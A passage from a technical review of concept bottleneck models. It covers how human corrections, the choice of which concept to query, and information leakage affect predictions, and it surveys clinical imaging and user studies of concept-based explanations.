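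They then entered wrong values on purpose. Hard and soft CBMs lost accuracy quickly, the CEM tolerated a few mistakes before it declined, and the side-channel model hardly changed. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector in a CEM still carries useful information about the image. That information limits the effect of a radiologist's mistakes, but it can also prevent a radiologist's correct changes from overruling the model. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) similarly reports that, across several designs, models that gained more from right corrections tended to lose more from wrong ones.

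The better response depends on how often people's corrections are right. For example, if a right correction raises accuracy by 2 points and a wrong one lowers it by 6, corrections help on average only when more than 75% of them are right.

*Measuring What Matters* compared perfect corrections with fallible ones on its artificial robot task. The table shows an ordinary CBM's accuracy when corrections cover at most one, at most three, or all of the concepts the model is uncertain about.

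| Source of the corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One perfect correction achieves nearly all of the possible gain. One correction from an expert works better than many, probably because the later ones add mistakes and little useful information. The language model's corrections make the CBM slightly worse.

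### Choosing which concept to ask about

If one good question can be worth more than ten, the model needs a rule for choosing it. A simple rule is to ask about the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. A different one is to ask about the concept whose answer should change the prediction most. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the expected change for concept $i$ as

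$$(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the concept's predicted probability, $\hat y$ is the current label prediction, and $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the predictions after each possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.

For the X-ray in the first section, with a fracture probability of 0.81, the two rules rank the concepts in opposite order:

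| | Score | Uncertainty (bits) | Fracture probability if absent | Fracture probability if present | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the outline | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.086 |
| Displaced fragment | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| Swelling | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.004 |

The swelling score is the least certain, but the diagnosis is the same whether or not there is swelling. Although the score for the break has only a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance matters more because correcting the error would reverse the diagnosis.

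In Shin and colleagues' experiments, both rules usually did much better than choosing concepts at random. On CUB, halving the species error took 43 randomly chosen concepts but only 12 chosen by uncertainty. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images with clinical concepts, the expected-change rule worked best, though its lead over random choice was smaller. The CUB figures overstate how much the rule reduces a person's work, because they count every wing colour as a separate question. When each question covered a whole group of concepts, halving the error took 11 randomly chosen groups or 7 chosen by uncertainty, out of 28.

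For $k$ concepts, the expected change requires $2k+2$ runs of the label predictor, or 226 for the 112 bird concepts, while uncertainty requires one. If the label predictor is a single linear layer, these runs take almost no time compared with an expert's correction. Shin and colleagues found that asking random questions was competitive only when a correction took little time relative to running the model, which they consider unrealistic.

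Questions can also differ in cost. On a chest X-ray, a layperson can recognise a pacemaker or another support device, while an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician and some findings take a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the concept with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,U_i+\beta\,I_i-\gamma\,q_i,$$

where $U_i$ is the uncertainty about concept $i$, $I_i$ is its importance for the label and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. The method puts the three terms on a common scale and chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on validation data. After every answer, it recomputes the scores and asks the next question, until the budget runs out. With five questions, this was 5 to 10% more accurate than competing methods on birds, knees and chest X-rays.

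The importance term can understate a concept's importance because it averages the label probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current prediction, so a possible rise and a possible fall partly cancel. In the X-ray example, it gives the displaced fragment an importance of 0.026 and the break 0.021. Averaging the sizes of the changes instead gives 0.084 for the fragment and 0.097 for the break, which ranks the break first.

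Both approaches depend on accurate probabilities, and Chauhan and colleagues calibrate theirs before using them. But calibration on ordinary test images won't help if the score depends on the wrong evidence. A model that infers "break" from a plaster cast may be confident about every wrist in a cast, including one that has healed, so the rule would rarely select that concept for checking. A radiologist should therefore be free to correct concepts that the rule didn't select.

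The intervention-aware CEM in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) prepares for corrections during training, whereas the methods above add a rule to a finished model. It simulates sequences of corrections, uses a separate learned component to choose the concepts in each sequence, and penalises label errors made after the corrections. Training takes more computation because the model must also learn which concepts to choose.

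### The argument that some leakage is benign

Choosing good questions doesn't help if the right answer makes the prediction worse. In the earlier fracture example, changing the "break" score from 0.70 to 1 erased the information that the fracture was spiral. Many researchers conclude that leakage undermines corrections, a view that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* repeated in November 2026. In his 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that whether it does depends on where the model stores the leaked information. If the concept set is incomplete, the model needs some leakage to be accurate, and a correction is safe if it leaves the leaked information intact.

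He splits the representation of each concept into a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it doesn't. Leakage is benign under two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

All the residuals together, $R$, must contain whatever the image $X$ reveals about the label $Y$ beyond the true concepts $C$. In the fracture example, this is the half bit that distinguishes transverse fractures from spiral ones. The other condition is localisation:

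$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

The subscript $-i$ means "all concepts except $i$", and $\hat C$ stands for the model's representations. Any information that concept $i$ adds about the label must come from the part that a correction changes. For "break", that information is the 1 bit that separates healthy bones from fractures. A model with one number for the break and another for the crack's direction could meet both conditions, and correcting the first number would not change the second.

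To encourage this, he adds the label loss after a full correction, meaning that every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This promotes sufficiency for a simple reason. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains given the true concepts and the residuals:

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

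$H(Y\mid C)$ depends only on the data, so the model can lower this minimum only by putting more information about the label into the residuals. The proof assumes that corrections leave the residuals unchanged.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises, even though the loss doesn't enforce it, because training favours simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections enter the network is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network to classify bird species, without any concept labels in its loss. During training, he set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values and penalised wrong species predictions. The network learned to respond well to corrections, and its own values for these neurons predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

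His main comparison uses 22 bird concepts. A side-channel model with 500 unnamed numbers and the full-correction loss identified 73.31% of species, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained CBM, and did better over the whole range of corrections. Its concept AUC was almost the same, at 0.937 against 0.939. For each species, the two label predictors shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights, close to the 4.45 shared by two independently trained CBMs with different random starts. Without the full-correction loss, the side-channel model shared only 2.01 with the CBM.

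These results show that a large side channel does not necessarily make a model unresponsive to corrections. The overlap in weights is weaker evidence that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. Five concepts with a weight of 1 can have less total influence than 500 unnamed numbers with a weight of 0.1 each, and comparing only the top five would miss this. The independence test described earlier measures the side channel's influence more directly.

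The loss also can't preserve information that a correction overwrites. Espinosa Zarlenga tried the loss on a jointly trained soft CBM with nine animal concepts. Without corrections, the model was more accurate than an independently trained CBM, but its accuracy fell as he corrected more concepts. Each correction replaced a score that carried additional information about the animal.

### A proof that right corrections can still do harm

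Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that the two conditions don't prevent harm.

A residual can compensate for an error in a concept score, so correcting the score can make the prediction worse. Suppose the true concept value and the true label are both 1, and the label predictor adds the concept score to a hidden residual. A score of 0.4 and a residual of 0.6 give the correct prediction of 1. If a person corrects the score to 1, the residual stays at 0.6 and the prediction becomes 1.6.

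The proof uses a similar dependence. Let the known concept $C$ and a hidden factor $U$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be $Y=C+10U$. The model gets $C$ wrong in 1% of cases. Its residual records only whether $U$ differs from the model's concept score. The label predictor can compute $U$ from the residual and the score.

Suppose $C$ is 1, $U$ is 0 and the model wrongly gives the concept a score of 0. The residual is 0 because the score and $U$ are equal. From these, the label predictor computes $U$ as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. If a person corrects the score to 1, the residual stays at 0, which still indicates that the score and $U$ are equal. The label predictor then computes $U$ as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1.

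Localisation holds exactly in this example, and the residual is only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency. This shortfall approaches zero as concept errors become rarer, but replacing the 10 in the formula with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large.

The theorem is less alarming for classifiers, since the harm can grow without limit only because the label is a number that can be arbitrarily large. The correction leaves the share of wrong predictions at 1%, so an accuracy test would show no harm. Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that his conditions describe the concept representations and can't by themselves guarantee that the label predictor will respond well. It matters more to developers whether the full-correction loss, which also trains the label predictor, prevents harm in practice.

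### Harm before the last correction

The full-correction loss covers only the case in which every concept has its true value, but a busy radiologist may correct two concepts out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the change in the average label loss:

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing.$$

$\mathcal R_S$ is the average loss with the concepts in $S$ corrected, and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the average loss with no corrections. If $\mathcal R_S - \mathcal R_\varnothing$ is positive, the corrections made the predictions worse. For example, if the loss is 0.50 without corrections, 0.62 after correcting one concept and 0.40 after correcting both, then correcting both helps, but stopping after the first leaves the predictions worse than no correction.

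Their monotonicity loss penalises every such rise:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the label loss for one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept. In the example, the step from 0.50 to 0.62 would add a penalty of 0.12, and the step down to 0.40 would add nothing. With many concepts there are too many possible steps to check, so training samples five at random for each batch of images. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

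Verghese and colleagues tested all 120 orders of correction on artificial data with five known concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. The full-correction loss made the final result beneficial, but some harm remained along the way. Adding the monotonicity loss cut the largest harm by up to 99.7%, although on its own it improved the final result less than the full-correction loss did. Orders with a harmful step were more common when the label depended more on concepts missing from the list.

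The bird study used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, drawn from CUB's 312 per-image attributes. For each set, it trained three models on CLIP features, each with 32 unnamed numbers in a side channel, and tested them with the same 512 random orders of correction. An order counted as harmful if the average label loss at any intermediate point was higher than without corrections, even by as little as 0.00000001.

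| | Neither loss | Full-correction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy without corrections | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Change in label loss after all 50 corrections | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest harm along the way | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful step | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Mean squared error of the concept scores | 0.1410 | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The harms counted in the 91.2% were very small on average. A rise of 0.0054 in the label loss corresponds to the probability of the correct species falling from 0.500 to 0.497. With both losses, the largest harm corresponds to a fall from 0.500 to 0.4998. These are averages over 2,374 test photographs, so a correction could still harm an individual prediction much more.

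The benefits were just as small. With the full-correction loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the label loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.501. A model whose predictions didn't depend on its concepts would have no harmful steps, so a low rate of harm doesn't show that corrections are useful. CUB's noisy per-image labels may explain part of the weak response, since some of the corrections were probably wrong.

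The study also may not be a fair test of Espinosa Zarlenga's method, because it gave the full-correction loss a weight of 1 on birds, while he chose weights of 5 or 10. But some harm persisted on the artificial data, where Verghese and colleagues tried weights up to 1,000.

Some of the harmful steps may come from combinations of concept values that no bird has. If a person sets "black wing" to present and the score for "red wing" stays high, the label predictor receives two wing colours at once. Correcting whole groups of concepts would avoid many such cases. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also note that their random orders differ from the order a selection rule would choose.

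Although the two papers disagree, both accept that a model with missing concepts needs information from elsewhere. Whether that information is harmless depends on how the label predictor combines it with corrected concepts, so a developer has to test the corrections people will actually make.

### Testing partial corrections

The following procedure requires test images with concept labels for each image, preferably from people who resemble the eventual users.

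1. Decide in advance what a correction does. Fix the values for "present" and "absent", the groups that change together, and what happens when a part isn't visible. For logits, try more than one pair of values, since a poor choice can look like a fault in the model.
2. Correct one, two, three and five groups per image before correcting them all. Use the selection rule planned for the finished system, and repeat the test with several hundred random orders because users won't always follow the rule.
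3. After every step, record the label accuracy, the label loss and the number of predictions that changed in each direction. If 40 out of 1,000 images become right and 20 become wrong, accuracy rises by two points, but the corrections have still spoiled 20 correct predictions.
4. Set a threshold for meaningful harm, such as a fall of 0.05 in the probability of the correct label. Report how many individual images cross it and how large the worst falls are. Counting every tiny rise in the average loss would make almost any model look unsafe.
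5. Shuffle the corrections between images as a control. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a shuffle that preserves how many concepts are present in each image and how common each concept is overall. If the shuffled corrections help as much as the real ones, the gain doesn't come from what the concepts mean.
6. Compare the corrected model with a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts, which is the minimum standard proposed with MixCEM. If that simpler classifier is more accurate, the side channel or the uncorrected scores are holding the model back.
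7. Repeat the test with wrong answers at the rate users produce them, including the mistakes they tend to share. Stop asking questions at the point where another answer no longer improves accuracy, which may be after the first.

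## Evidence from medical imaging and from studies with users

Nearly all the corrections described so far came from recorded labels instead of people, and most of the images showed birds, faces or everyday objects. Studies with clinical images and real users can test three separate claims: that the concepts look sensible to a doctor, that the doctor decides better with them, and that patients benefit. Several studies have tested whether the concepts look sensible. The evidence on decisions comes from a small study with skin specialists and larger ones with lay people. None of the studies below measured patient outcomes.

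### Chest X-rays and the words in radiologists' reports

Radiologists describe what they see in written reports, which gives hospitals a ready source of concept labels. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, used such reports to train a CBM on 2,374 chest X-rays from the public collection MIMIC-CXR. Half were labelled as showing lung lesions and half as having no finding. A consultant radiologist read 100 reports and picked out 28 informative phrases. A program then searched every report for these phrases, skipping negative mentions.

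With 28 concepts, the model's highest-scoring concept captured only 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. Many phrases were rare or nearly synonymous, so a radiologist merged them into six groups, such as "mass" and "nodule". Merging raised the share captured to 97.1% and the F1 score for cancer from 0.757 to 0.942, compared with 0.780 for an InceptionV3 network without concepts. But one of the six groups is "unremarkable", which means a healthy scan, so for half of the images, naming the right concept is the same as giving the diagnosis.

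The follow-up model, XpertXAI, covers six labels, including pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained and tested it on 35,893 X-rays, using 17 concepts that a radiologist listed in about 20 minutes. XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.792 for a CBM that learned its concepts from the reports without expert guidance and 0.740 for InceptionV3. InceptionV3's F1 score is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), which can't happen if all three figures are averages of the same kind, so the size of XpertXAI's lead over InceptionV3 is uncertain.

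A radiologist with over 10 years of experience then scored the explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heat maps from three common methods mostly scored 0, and some highlighted areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of the cancerous ones, where its main fault was confusing masses with nodules. This is good evidence that the concepts look sensible, although it comes from one radiologist and one disease.

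XpertXAI's results are weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers, because its explanation consists of the two highest-scoring concepts, whether or not the label predictor relied on them. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network*, a paper on lung nodules, notes more generally that an explanation can look clinically sensible without reflecting how the model made its decision.

The newest model in this series, XpertCausal, ranks concepts by their contribution to the diagnosis. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, start from the fact that diseases cause findings. For each finding $k$, the model computes

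$$P(c_k=1\mid y)=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk}),$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to the finding, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance of seeing the finding without any of the listed diseases. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 0.1 for opacities and the link from pneumonia is 0.6. The probability of opacities is then 0.1 without pneumonia and $1-0.9\times0.4=0.64$ with it. Bayes' rule reverses the direction. If 20% of patients have pneumonia and no other disease is possible, seeing opacities raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.62. A radiologist decided which links could exist, and training adjusted their strengths.

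The test used 40,083 X-rays with 11 concepts and six labels.

| | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 |
| Same model, all links allowed | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 |
| InceptionV3 without concepts | 0.683 | 0.612 |

When the model could use every link, it learned a fairly strong one (0.46) from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", which makes no medical sense. The radiologist's restrictions therefore improved the model's accuracy and reasoning. The comparison with InceptionV3 is less convincing because the version without concepts may have been poorly trained. The same architecture predicted the 11 concepts with an average AUC of 0.801, and the diagnoses came from the same reports.

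XpertXAI's F1 score was also much lower here than in the 2025 paper, with different labels and fewer concepts, so its accuracy in one paper is a poor guide to its accuracy on another hospital's data. AUC also varied by concept, from 0.91 for "unremarkable" to 0.72 for "consolidation". Rafferty and colleagues leave a formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

### Convincing explanations of breast and lung images

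An explanation can fully follow medical guidelines and still describe something that isn't in the image. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of MedCBR, a model for breast cancer. The data included 1,875 ultrasound images with biopsy results and the mammography collection CBIS-DDSM. The concepts came from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, and a radiologist labelled 15 of them on the ultrasound images.

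MedCBR learns to match images with reports that a vision-language model wrote from the concept labels, the diagnosis and the guidelines. It also learns to predict the concepts and the diagnosis. A separate language model then turns these predictions into a written explanation. The table gives the AUC for cancer.

| | Ultrasound | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.848 | 0.796 |
| CLIP without concepts | 0.935 | 0.824 |
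| CLIP with a bottleneck and guideline reports | 0.920 | 0.831 |
| MedCBR | 0.942 | 0.840 |

MedCBR has no bottleneck, so a radiologist who corrects a concept can change the explanation but not the predicted probability of cancer. Requiring the model to predict the diagnosis from the concepts alone lowers its score by 2.2 points on ultrasound and 0.9 on mammography (third row).

A radiologist who didn't know the diagnoses scored the written explanations for 20 cases. MedGemma, a general medical model, scored 100% for both interpreting the concepts and combining them, but it detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammography. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models select whichever concepts give the simplest explanation, even when the image doesn't support them. MedCBR detected 82.5% of the cancers on ultrasound and 78.7% on mammography. Radiologists detected more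 (93.9% and 90.8%) but also raised more false alarms.

Concepts can also add little to a measurement that doctors already have. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes models that predict eight attributes of lung nodules, using radiologists' ratings of 2,610 nodules on CT scans. With the better of two backbones, the predictions explained only 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of subtlety. Combining the attributes with nodule size predicted cancer about as well as size alone, which a doctor could not tell from a list of each attribute's contribution to the prediction.

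The shortage of expert labels is part of the difficulty. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) trained CBMs on mammograms and images of lung nodules with different amounts of concept labelling. When at most 20% of the training data had concept labels, adding prior knowledge about how findings relate to diagnoses improved the concept predictions. Vision-language models without task-specific training were not reliable enough for fine details of tumours.

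### Skin images and vertebral fractures

A vision-language model trained on medical images can do better. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues trained MONET on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from the medical literature (*Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, 2023). It scores how well a medical term fits an image, as CLIP does for everyday phrases. Board-certified dermatologists verified its concept labels, which were more accurate than those of models trained on existing labelled datasets. Developers can use these labels to look for bias in a dataset, examine an existing classifier or build a CBM. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), published when the work appeared in *Nature Medicine*, describes greater transparency and trustworthiness as a potential benefit. The dermatologists' check is evidence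 that the concepts look sensible, but it doesn't test whether doctors diagnose better with them.

For fractures, researchers have mostly looked for concepts in networks trained only to give a diagnosis. Engstler, Keicher and colleagues, in *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, trained such a network on CT scans of 10,675 vertebrae, 1,246 of them fractured. It reached an AUC of 0.947. They selected the 10 of its 512 units that were most often active in fractured vertebrae, and asked two experts with a combined 22 years in spine imaging what these units detected. The experts could interpret seven of the units but not the other three. One of the seven, they said, detected damage to the lower endplate, the surface that borders the disc below.

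The selection method counts how often a unit is active in fractured vertebrae but doesn't compare this with how often it is active in healthy ones, so a unit that responds to every vertebra would rank at the top. One of the seven named units responds to the spongy bone inside the vertebra, which healthy vertebrae also have. The experts saw only fractured examples, so they couldn't have noticed the problem. A smaller training set, with 254 fractured vertebrae, produced no recognisable units.

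*Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024) introduces ProtoVerse, a classifier that compares each vertebra with learned image patches for healthy bone and for two grades of fracture. The healthy patches emphasise straight edges, and the fracture patches show different degrees of deformity. A doctor can see which patch matched and where, but has to work out what the patch and the matching area have in common.

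### Do people decide better with concepts?

To test whether concepts improve users' decisions, researchers have to compare the same kind of decision with and without them. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* has a suitable design, although its model shows boxes and confidence scores instead of concepts. Five physicians read 82 X-rays without help, then read them again with the model's output four weeks later. A study of concepts would also need a session in which the physicians see only the model's diagnosis, because any improvement might otherwise come from the diagnosis alone.

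Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a CBM with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged 10 skin images with help from the model, which used 22 clinical concepts and was right about seven of the images. Seven participants changed concept values, 93 times in total. In 48 cases, they moved a value once to nearly 0 or 1, which looks like a correction. The other 45 were repeated or partial changes, which look more like tests of how the model would react. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Every participant had access to the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts improved the diagnoses.

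Furby and colleagues also compared eight groups of 13 lay people, 104 in total, playing Blackjack. Concept explanations made players agree with the model more often but didn't make their moves significantly more accurate. Agreement helps only when the model is right, and the researchers report that some of the players' trust was misplaced.

The strongest evidence comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the answers of 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged 10 items with one of four kinds of support. The model had six concepts and always classified eight of the 10 items correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

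| Accuracy of participants | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People did significantly better in both tasks with concepts than without support. But the differences between concepts and the label alone were not significant, and people with concepts were only two or three points more accurate than the model by itself.

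Concepts did not reliably protect people from the model's mistakes. For emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrow images that the model got wrong, the published averages imply the opposite pattern, with people right about 69% of the time without support and only about 50% with fixed concepts. These are rough estimates, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences for these images. Still, a list of plausible features may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

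People also left most of the model's concept errors alone, changing 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22% for emails. They changed only 5% of the correct values for sparrows and 9% for emails, but there are usually far more correct values than wrong ones. If one value in 10 is wrong, people changing values at the sparrow rates would change 3.3 wrong values and 4.5 correct ones in every 100. Some changes to correct values were probably experiments, but a system that stores every change as a correction would record them as model errors.

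About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Bogani and colleagues take this as a sign that active use matters, but it may also mean that more careful people chose to use the controls. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

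Overall trust in the model hardly varied with the type of support. Participants who changed concepts rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its concept errors. Lower trust may be appropriate, since the model is wrong about one item in five.

The sparrow test was also easier than most clinical work. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. They conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use the controls. Radiology tasks are hard, but findings such as consolidation are much more difficult to recognise than a striped chest.

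Even if doctors become more accurate, patients may not benefit. Detecting a hairline fracture that would have healed anyway doesn't change the outcome, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to assign patients or clinics at random to care with or without the concept display, then compare missed injuries, unnecessary procedures and recovery.

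### Removing a misleading concept

Correcting a concept score fixes the prediction for only one image, so if a doctor notices that the model treats a plaster cast as a sign of fracture, the model itself has to change. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let users delete such concepts and then retrain the model with a method called CBDebug.

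Deleting the concept may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information. CBDebug therefore uses the deleted concept's scores to find the training images that follow the misleading pattern, and gives those images less weight. For example, 45 of 50 fractured wrists might be in a cast, but only 5 of 50 healthy ones. If casts and fractures were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 25 images. The method gives each fractured wrist in a cast a weight of 25/45 = 0.56 and each fractured wrist without one a weight of 25/5 = 5. With longer concept lists, it can't count combinations this way, so it estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. It also adds pieces of the unwanted concept to some training images without changing their labels, which further weakens the association.

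Six computer science graduate students tested the method on two datasets. Waterbirds contains land and water birds on misleading backgrounds, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives accuracy for the group of images on which each model did worst, such as water birds on land. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, while the post-hoc CBM uses phrases.

| | Original | Concepts removed | CBDebug |
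|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts without retraining made the post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had few concepts and depended heavily on the deleted ones. Retraining more than made up for the loss, although the results for Waterbirds varied widely between sessions. The users often disagreed about which phrases to delete, with average agreement of only 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift.

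The only medical test used skin lesions and involved no doctors. A language model chose the concepts to delete, and deleting them raised the AUC from 0.393 to 0.580. The original model did worse than chance because the associations it had learned didn't hold in the test images, and 0.580 is still far too low for clinical use. Doctors also can't delete a shortcut that isn't on the concept list. If the shortcut has leaked into the score for a listed concept such as "swelling", deleting that concept would remove useful evidence too.

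### What a clinical team should require

The team should test each concept separately, on images from the hospital that will use the model. At least two specialists should label these images independently, because many of the studies above relied on a single radiologist. The team should also measure how often a positive score is right, which depends on how common the finding is. Suppose a model detects 90% of displaced fragments and wrongly reports a fragment in 10% of the images without one. If 5% of patients have a displaced fragment, only 32% of the positive scores are right.

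Small tests can't rule out frequent errors. Even if a specialist approves all 20 explanations in a test, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The team should also see the results of the leakage and grounding tests, and a comparison with the simplest available predictor, such as nodule size.

The next step is a reader study with the clinicians who will use the model, comparing no support, the diagnosis alone, and the diagnosis with concepts. It should include many cases that the model gets wrong and report them separately, since the overall average can hide the harm from persuasive mistakes. If clinicians can change the scores, the study should also record how often their changes correct a score and how often they introduce an error.

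Until such a study shows a benefit, a concept score can prompt a clinician to look at the image again, but nobody should copy it into a patient's report as a finding. To claim later that patients benefit, the team will need a trial that measures their outcomes.
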